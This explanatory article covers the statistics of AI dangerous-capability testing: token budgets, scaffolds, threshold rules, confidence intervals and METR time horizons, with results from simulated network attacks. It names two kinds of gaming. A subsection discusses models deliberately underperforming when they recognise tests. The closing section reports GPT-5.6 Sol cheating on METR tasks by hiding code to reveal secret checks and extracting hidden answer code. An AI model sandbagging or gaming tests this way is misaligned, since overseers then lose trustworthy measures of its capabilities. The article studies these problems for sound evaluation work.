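McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, however, the gain is small mainly because the budget rose by only a third, and scores were climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. Both slopes are rough because FrontierMath had only 12 tasks and the researchers had to estimate TerminalBench's usual budget from a time limit.

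HealthBench scores barely changed even when the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, large budgets should matter more for cyber tests than for written questions about laboratory work.

AISI also found that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A task that takes ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

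The token budget therefore affects estimates of the longest task a model can do reliably. AISI estimates that the best models can complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours with 50 million. The increase is believable, but the 14-hour figure is shaky, because AISI had earlier reported that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours and that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate such an estimate.

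### Drawing the curve and finding its end

A developer can use one set of long runs to measure A's success rate at every budget up to the length of those runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. If A solves a task after 8 million tokens of a 50-million-token run, the task counts as a failure for any budget below 8 million and as a success for any larger one. This assumes that A would not have worked differently if told it had fewer tokens.

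It is harder to tell whether the curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the success rate rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two new successes during that doubling are enough to exceed the limit. The hypothetical developer has only 100 runs. Even if none of them succeeded during the last doubling, the true gain could still be about 3 points, a rate of 10 per tenfold increase. A curve that looks flat after 100 runs is therefore weak evidence that a bigger budget wouldn't help.

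A flat curve can also reflect how the scaffold handles a record too long for the model to read. Many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the model wrote a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

Without compaction, a model may be unable to use a large token budget. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record at every step, a 200,000-token context window fills up after 100 steps. By then the model has used about 10 million tokens, including rereading. Raising the budget to 50 million would change nothing, and the curve would look flat beyond 10 million.

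OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its own simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction to preserve the relevant information. A test without compaction would have underestimated the model. The size of the effect will vary, because the summaries that compaction produces can leave out a password or an address that the model needs later. Testers should check that each model can work from these summaries before attributing a plateau to the model.

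### What a success would cost

The right budget also depends on what an attacker could afford. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even an attacker with little money could pay that, so a developer would struggle to justify a much lower limit by claiming attackers couldn't afford more.

Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts at $10 each costs $500 per success. Despite the low success rate, $500 is a small sum for a criminal who expects to steal much more. OpenAI also recommends considering the cost per success where testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

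The cost per success is usually lowest at a moderate budget. If runs that stop at $1 succeed 1% of the time, each success costs $100. If runs that stop at $4 succeed 10% of the time, the cost falls to $40, and if runs that stop at $16 succeed 30% of the time, it rises to about $53. With very small budgets almost every run fails, and with very large ones the money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker may therefore not choose the budget that gives the highest score.

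This measure is very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in ten $10 runs gives an estimate of $100 per success, but the 95% interval for the success rate puts the cost between about $22 and $4,000. The measure also leaves out the consequences of getting caught, which may matter more to an attacker than the price of tokens.

Attackers can spend the same money on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised scores by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, where a model mostly needs another guess. On the three tests where the model works with tools over many steps, the gain was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the largest budgets. Splitting the budget lowered the scores of some of the newest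 models on FrontierMath.

Very long runs eventually become a poor use of money too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated the quality of their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. The best of ten independent attempts has 10 to 1 odds of beating a single attempt, so making ten times as many attempts and keeping the best is worth 400 Elo points. Every system kept improving with longer runs, but at the largest budgets each gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that stage, spending the extra tokens on new attempts would have improved the results more, at least for someone who could recognise the best one.

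Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts is correct suits a user who can tell which one is correct, as a cyberattacker usually can by seeing whether a break-in worked. A novice in a laboratory often can't tell, so this scoring would exaggerate how much the model helps them.

### Testing both models in both scaffolds

The hypothetical developer has so far compared models A and B in one scaffold. It now also runs both models in a second scaffold, with the same 100 tasks and budget. Researchers call this a crossed design.

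| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Gain from scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Model B | 55% | 73% | 18 points |
| A's lead | 7 points | −3 points | |

If the developer published A's 70% beside B's 55%, A would seem to lead by 15 points. Seven of those points are A's lead in scaffold 1, and the other eight are what A gained from scaffold 2. If the developer published A's 62% beside B's 73%, B would seem to lead by 11 points. The scores in both pairs are real, and a company could choose whichever pair favored its product.

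The mismatched comparison also looks like stronger evidence than the fair ones. A's 15-point lead is statistically significant because it exceeds its margin of error, which is about 13 points under the usual formula for separate scores. But that margin covers only chance variation, not the effect of using different scaffolds. With margins of about 9 points, as in the earlier paired comparison, neither A's 7-point lead in scaffold 1 nor B's 3-point lead in scaffold 2 is significant.

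The full table shows that scaffold 2 raises B's score and probably A's. The developer can't tell which model is better, because their averages over the two scaffolds, 66% for A and 64% for B, are far too close. Scaffold 2 seems to help B by 10 points more than it helps A, but that difference has a margin of error of about 12.5 points, so the apparent reversal in the models' ranking could be due to chance.

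For a capability claim, the developer should use the scaffold 2 scores, because a capable attacker would not choose the weaker scaffold. B scored 5 points below the 60% threshold in scaffold 1 but 13 points above it in scaffold 2, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 82%.

### When only mismatched scores exist

Readers often have only two scores from different scaffolds, 70% for A and 55% for B. They may not know whether the token budgets matched, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked didn't report one.

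The best remedy is to run one of the missing combinations. Testing B in scaffold 2 would take 100 runs, or about $1,000 at AISI's average cost, and would turn A's 15-point lead into a 3-point deficit. Testing A in scaffold 1 would cost about the same and leave A ahead by 7. Testing B in scaffold 2 is more useful for judging danger, because it shows what B can do with better software. Either test makes the comparison fair for one scaffold, but the tester needs both to see whether the scaffold changes the ranking.

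Outsiders usually cannot do this if the tasks are private. They can estimate how much the scaffold might matter from published results, such as the 15-point difference that was the largest Epoch AI reported on software problems. If scaffold 2 would add between 0 and 15 points to B's score, A's lead is between 15 points and zero, before allowing for noise. That range is too narrow here, because B gains 18 points. Borrowed estimates are therefore useful mainly when a lead is very large, or when the model with the weaker scaffold scored higher.

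Otherwise, readers should not rank the models. They can still say that A with scaffold 2 solved 70% of the tasks and B with scaffold 1 solved 55%, which is useful to a customer choosing between those two products. A developer deciding on safeguards can often do without a ranking but needs to know how B performs with the better scaffold.

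## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

The hypothetical developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 60%. In the first scaffold, Model A scored 62% and Model B 55%, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The developer needs a rule for deciding whether scores like these cross the threshold. It should write the rule down before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which rule would exempt the model from the extra safeguards.

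### Three rules for one score

Under the simplest rule, the developer compares the score itself with the threshold, so A has crossed it and B has not. Two other rules use the margin of error. Under a lower-bound rule, the developer treats the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of the margin is above 60%. Under an upper-bound rule, it treats the threshold as crossed unless the upper end is below 60%.

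Each of these two rules guards against error in only one direction, so the developer can use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors from the score rather than 1.96. This gives bounds of 54% and 70% for A, and 47% and 63% for B.

| Rule | Model A (62%) | Model B (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Lower bound | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Upper bound | Crossed | Crossed |

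The size of the test determines how far a score must be from 60% before the rules agree:

| Tasks, each run once | Highest score that clears a model under the upper-bound rule | Lowest score that counts as crossed under the lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 51% | 69% |
| 400 | About 56% | About 64% |
| 1,600 | About 58% | About 62% |

No rule avoids all mistakes. The next table shows how often the developer would treat the threshold as crossed if it used 100 tasks to test models with various true pass rates.

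| True pass rate | Score alone | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Under 1% | 38% |
| 55% | 18% | Under 1% | 76% |
| 60% | 54% | 4% | 96% |
| 70% | 99% | 63% | Over 99% |

With the lower-bound rule, the developer would miss a model 10 points above the threshold more than a third of the time. With the upper-bound rule, it would wrongly flag 38% of models that are 10 points below the threshold. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would reduce those false alarms to about 1%.

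### Which mistake is worse

Luettgau and colleagues recommend using the probability that a model is above the threshold, which was roughly 65% for A and 15% for B. According to decision theory, if a miss causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F, the developer minimizes its average loss by treating the threshold as crossed whenever this probability exceeds F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and only A needs the safeguards. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 9% and both models need them.

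The same formula shows how much weight each rule gives to misses and false alarms. Comparing the score alone with the threshold makes sense if the two are equally bad. The upper-bound rule calls for action at a probability of about 5%, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower-bound rule requires about 95%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, and that is very hard to defend when the harm in question is a major cyberattack or an epidemic.

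A ratio of 19 to 1 in the other direction isn't obviously right either. False alarms delay useful products and block people who defend computer systems, and staff may stop taking a test seriously if it keeps flagging harmless models. The ratio should also depend on the safeguard. Extra monitoring takes little effort and is easy to remove, so a developer can start it on weak evidence. Withholding a model is much more disruptive and calls for stronger evidence, unless the alternative is to publish the weights, which can't be undone.

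The choice of rule also determines who has the burden of proof. Under the lower-bound rule, a small test helps a developer that would rather not cross its threshold, because a model has to score 80% on 25 tasks to count as crossing it. Under the upper-bound rule, a test of that size hurts the developer, because the model must score 40% or less to be cleared. The developer controls the model, the tasks and the budget, so it seems fair that it should provide the evidence. This is harder on a university group whose model nobody thinks is dangerous, but such a group could reasonably show instead that its model is clearly weaker than one that has already passed a large test.

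### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Realistic tests are slow, so a developer may have to decide based on ten runs. For example, AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview ten times each on The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. The version it reported on in April 2026 succeeded three times, and the newer checkpoint (saved version) it reported on in May succeeded six times.

For one success in ten, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −9% to 29%, and for no successes it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate rather than the measured one. For a measured rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, its ends are:

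(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 11% to 60% for the April result and 31% to 83% for the May result. The April interval given earlier, 7% to 65%, is wider because it comes from an exact method that guarantees at least 95% coverage, whereas the coverage of Wilson intervals is close to 95% on average. If the invented developer's 60% threshold applied to this attack, both checkpoints would count as having crossed it under the upper-bound rule and neither would under the lower-bound rule.

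Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could explain the gap between the two checkpoints. If the 20 attempts, nine of them successful, were randomly divided into two groups of ten, the successes would be split at least as unevenly as 3 to 6 in 37% of cases. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

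A difference that could be due to luck is not evidence that two models are equal. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, but this is a mistake when there are few runs. For example, a model that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts has an interval of 24% to 76%, which would contain the interval of almost any model of moderate ability.

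Larger differences show up even in small samples. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If Sol also had 12 attempts, chance alone would produce a split that extreme less than once in a million times.

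| Test and model | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

If the interrupted run counted as a failure, the lower end of GPT-6 Astra's interval would fall from 74% to 65%, still above a 60% threshold. All of these intervals apply only to further attempts at the same simulated network. Twelve runs on a single network cannot measure how much results would vary from one company's network to another's.

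### Why one success can be enough

If the threshold is whether a model can carry out a certain attack at all, one genuine success shows that it can, so the developer does not need to know the success rate. A model can guess the answer to a five-option question 20% of the time, but completing 32 dependent steps of a network attack requires a good deal of the relevant skill.

The exact success rate matters little here. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI's post in May gives 3 of 10. Either figure shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack. Similarly, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. That is good evidence that Astra has the skills, but not of how reliably it uses them.

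Even a low success rate may worry a developer. One success in ten trials gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. At the bottom of that range, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators need to check how a model achieved a single success before relying on it. A fault in the set-up gave the Astra models more access to Zero Energy than AISI had intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the fault let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The successes therefore show that the models can take over this network from a partly compromised position, but not that they can get in from outside.

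A success also shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. After the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI drew no firm conclusion about well-defended networks, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

### What a string of failures rules out

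Failures are much weaker evidence. If a model never succeeds in n attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with a rate of up to 3%.

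Whether a 3% success rate is safe depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). The table applies the same calculation to the upper bounds.

| Failed attempts in testing | Highest success rate consistent with them | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
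|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

To keep the last figure at 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt they expect an attacker to make, or about 1,170 failed attempts if they expect 20. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 1,170 runs would cost almost $200,000, compared with less than $3,400 for the attacker's 20.

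The threat model therefore has to specify the number of attempts before testing begins. Money is rarely the main limit on that number. An attacker who sets off an alarm may get only one or two attempts at a given company but can move on to the next, so the total may be closer to the number of possible victims. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one network may not be.

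Few developers will pay for a thousand full attacks, so testing a single necessary step is often a more practical way to rule out harm. Records of failed runs can also show which step stopped the model. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The newer checkpoint later completed the whole attack.

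Zero successes on a hard category can also be misleading. Irregular found that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its "Elite" challenges on real software and hardware, but this does not show that Elite challenges are beyond these models. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Irregular's labels evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for these models, so a model could start solving Elite challenges before it has mastered the Medium ones.

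### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Testers can save money by deciding during the evaluation how many times to run each item. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes repeating each item until its estimate is precise or stable enough, then putting the remaining effort into the uncertain items. In a typical evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, this cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%. The method is more cautious with weak models, where a rare success matters most. AISI has released a free tool for this, described in its *Optimal stopping*.

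Stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough is much safer than stopping once the result is favourable. A tester who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the upper bound falls below the threshold has several chances to get a low bound by luck. In a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, five evenly spaced checks raise that rate to about 14%. A tester who wants to stop as soon as a model looks safe therefore needs a stricter bound at each check. Stopping at the first genuine success is fine if the only question is whether the model can do the task at all.

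### Safety margins for errors outside the interval

All the rules so far allow for chance but not for systematic error. Model B's upper bound was 63% in the first scaffold, but the model scored 73% in the second. In the second scaffold, both A (70%) and B cross the 60% threshold under all three rules.

To allow for such errors, a developer can set an alert level below the threshold and start preparing safeguards when a model reaches it. Suppose the invented developer had tested only one scaffold and thought a better one might add 15 points, like the largest effect Epoch AI found on software problems. It would then set the alert level at 45%. Because chance also affects scores, a model would have to score 36% or less on 100 tasks, or about 41% or less on 400, to stay clear of that level. This margin would still have been too small for B, which gained 18 points, so the developer should treat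 15 points as an informed guess and keep looking for better scaffolds.

A fixed margin in points makes less sense for very hard tasks. If a model solves 2% of them, the developer cannot usefully subtract 15 points and would do better to estimate how much a stronger set-up might multiply the odds of success.

Another approach is to give testers advantages that attackers lack. Shah and colleagues recommend this when testers try to get past a model's safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers do. For instance, testers might know exactly how the safeguards work or face weaker ones. The same idea applies to capability tests. A model that fails even when it starts inside the network and has generous hints is less likely to succeed without these advantages.

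#### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals can matter more than any statistical margin. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where the threshold is 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The upper bound on the first score is below the threshold and the lower bound on the second is above it, so the same answers can place the model confidently on either side, depending on how refusals are scored. Counting every refusal as correct allows for the largest error refusals could cause, so if a model still scores below the threshold, refusals cannot be the reason.

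A model might also fail on purpose, for example because it recognises a test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. No reasonable margin of error accounts for this, because a model that can hide a skill could score almost anything. The developer needs to check separately for deliberate failure, for example by looking for easy tasks that the model fails while passing harder ones. It could also train the model briefly on worked solutions to similar tasks, since a sudden jump in the score would suggest that the model already had most of the skill. Until such checks find no sign of deliberate failure, a low score from a model that can recognise tests is weak evidence of safety, however many tasks the developer ran.

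#### Contaminated and saturated tests

Contamination usually raises scores, so it is more likely to make a model look too dangerous than too safe. A developer can therefore accept a low score on an old public test, but should confirm a high one on new tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. The gap may reflect harder vulnerabilities as well as contamination.

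If the threshold were 60%, Astra would be above it under every rule on the old test. On the new test, which is cleaner but has only 20 vulnerabilities, the upper bound would be about 57%, so Astra would be below the threshold under every rule. A developer that relied only on the new test would therefore have cleared Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical based on other evidence.

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, and it then gives little information about how much more they can do. Only six of AISI's short cyber tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. These results cannot rule out that the model would also solve tasks that take an expert 20 or 40 hours. A wider margin does not help, because the test has no harder tasks on which the model could fail. The developer has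 to build a harder test or treat the higher capability level as not ruled out.

The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for performance on this network, since better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve it. It is less clear for attacks on real companies, because Zero Energy had no human defenders and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons.

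### Precaution and alert levels in practice

The large developers rely more on judgement than on a stated confidence level, but some of their decisions follow the logic of the upper-bound rule. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it still could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5.5 for CB-2 partly by comparing it with an earlier model. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but small improvements can add up. If each of five models is 3 points better than the last, the fifth is 15 points better than the one the developer originally cleared. Comparing each new model with that original one would show the total improvement.

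Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind prepares safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. They argue that severe harms call for this precaution because developers must start work before there is clear evidence of danger. An alert level therefore has to allow for progress in capabilities as well as measurement error.

AISI's forecasts show how large that allowance might be. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 2.4 times in six months. At that rate, a developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards for a model that can complete ten-hour tasks should begin when its models can complete tasks of about four hours. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would have had the developer wait until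 about six hours. The next two models AISI tested exceeded the faster trend.

Models can also improve between releases. AISI noted that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview changed AISI's estimate of what the best models can do, although the model's name stayed the same. A developer that clears a model and then keeps training it should repeat the test before giving anyone the updated version.

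## Reporting a result and auditing a published one

Suppose the invented developer announces that Model A scored 62% on its cyber test, above the 60% threshold, and that Model B scored 55%, below it. Both numbers are correct, but readers would probably conclude that only A needs extra safeguards. That conclusion is inconsistent with the developer's own results, because B scored 73% in the second scaffold.

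### What a report has to state

The table lists the information readers need to judge a score and, for each item, a mistake they could easily make if the report left it out.

| What the report states | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| The claim, including the threshold and the kind of attacker | Treating evidence that A beats B as evidence that B is safe |
| The tasks and what they stand for | Expecting A to break into 62% of company networks because it broke into 62% of practice machines |
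| The number of tasks and the number of runs of each | Taking 25 tasks run four times each for 100 separate tasks |
| The confidence interval and the method behind it | Concluding from a score of 62% that A's true pass rate is above 60% |
| The scaffold and its tools | Ranking A's 70% in one scaffold above B's 55% in another |
| The budget of tokens, time and attempts | Comparing one model's best of five attempts with another model's only attempt |
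| Infrastructure faults and how the tester handled them | Taking a crashed machine for a lack of skill |
| The grading rule, including refusals and cheating | Mistaking a refusal for an inability to do the task |
| Any tasks, runs or set-ups left out | Taking the lowest of ten scores for a typical one |

A report should also identify the exact model version, because a developer can keep training a model without renaming it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test's code and every relevant setting.

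Exclusions are the hardest item for an outsider to check, since they don't show in a published score. The International Network recommends that testers record every setting they tried and discarded, with the reasons, and label each run as debugging, development or final. It also describes preregistration, in which testers write and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they get access to the model. If the draft includes the line "Model A solved __ of 100 tasks in scaffold 1", the developer will find it awkward to publish only the scaffold 2 result.

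### Three sets of advice

In January 2026 NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft guide to automated tests of language models. It presents its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The section on reporting covers statistical uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In that section, NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt or the conditions in the test environment. NIST also suggests that testers consider publishing the result of each task as well as the average. That would be especially useful for comparing models, because outsiders could then calculate paired differences.

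The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They ran 14 leading models more than 500 times in total and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, though they call their findings preliminary. They recommend running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary as well as the average. They also want testers to release transcripts, the full records of what a model did, because a final score does not show whether the model took a harmful step along the way. Their main concern is whether customers can depend on an agent, but an unreliable model can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry.

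*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that every report, for any kind of test, cover the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. The table above omits conflicts of interest, which matter whenever a company tests its own product or pays someone else to test it.

ISED also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. Those figures match the Wilson method, but the simpler formula gives 76% to 90%, so a report should name its method. ISED adds that if a second model scored 87%, the overlap between the intervals might mean there was no statistical reason to think the second model was better. That is right for these scores, but the paired difference would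 be a better guide.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) concerns a different kind of test. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than a specific capability. Some of its advice applies to both kinds. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the set-up so that others can reproduce the result.

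A report has to make clear whether a test measures propensity or capability, because a refusal means something different in each. In a propensity test, a refusal is part of the behaviour being measured, and it may be the right response or, for a person in crisis, the wrong one. In a capability test, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Even when the figures are accurate, a developer can't use a low capability score as proof of good behaviour or a high refusal rate as proof of low capability.

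All of this guidance is voluntary. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard form for results, argues that reporting standards have not kept pace with the use of evaluations. ISED expects such templates to become more common but warns that rigid ones could encourage developers to game them. A form with a field for the confidence interval would still be better than a percentage alone.

### What secrecy can justify

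A developer cannot safely publish a collection of working break-ins or detailed questions about making a weapon. ISED advises testers to withhold such material from the public, along with successful methods for getting past a model's safeguards. It also advises withholding part of any test, because later models may train on whatever is public. How much to withhold is still debated, but ISED thinks contamination would fall substantially only if testers withheld a large share.

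Keeping tasks secret limits what readers can learn about them, but it is a poor reason to leave out most of the other items. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a developer ran 100 tasks once each, or that six of the runs crashed. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose data Scale AI has withheld, and on which the best models answer about 67% correctly. A reader can work out that the margin of error is about 4 points if the questions are independent, but cannot judge whether a correct answer would help anyone make something harmful.

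ISED suggests that testers explain how they built and checked a secret set of tasks and, where possible, publish invented examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more. The hypothetical developer could publish a few old tasks that use flaws companies have since fixed, and ask an outside expert to report how closely the remaining tasks resemble them.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Readers would then depend on METR to judge evidence they cannot see, so a report also has to establish that METR is independent.

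METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reported that their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

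### How METR turns results into hours

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, and METR discloses enough about it for others to audit it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A ten-hour horizon does not mean the model can work for ten hours without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The tasks all involve software, so the result does not cover laboratory work or persuasion.

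METR runs a model on tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to many hours, then fits a curve called a logistic regression to the passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve comes from item response theory, with human time used as the measure of difficulty.

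If the test has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than H, the results determine H fairly well. For a very strong model, almost all the tasks are shorter than H, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. The next table gives the horizon for a model whose longest useful tasks take about eight hours, using three success rates on those tasks and three assumptions about how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles.

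| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Odds fall by a third per doubling | Odds fall by half per doubling | Odds fall by two thirds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 75% | About 52 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| 90% | About 340 hours | 72 hours | 32 hours |

The steepness of the curve doesn't affect the horizon at a success rate of 50%, but it changes the horizon more than tenfold at 90%. A few extra successes also change the horizon more for a strong model. In the middle column, raising the success rate from 75% to 90% triples the horizon.

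METR's published intervals show the same pattern. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2. For Claude Opus 4.6, the news site AIGazine reported an estimate of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, but the upper end is almost 7 times the estimate because the test had few tasks hard enough to rule out a very long horizon.

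In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person that long. If a model solved three of the five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%. Running the same five tasks again would reduce this uncertainty only a little. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is a more accurate summary than a precise figure.

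### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was a larger problem for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than the shortage of long tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

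METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column gives the assumption under which each result would be a fair measure of what the model can do honestly.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task without cheating |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model cheats just as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not |
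| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model could have solved the task without cheating |

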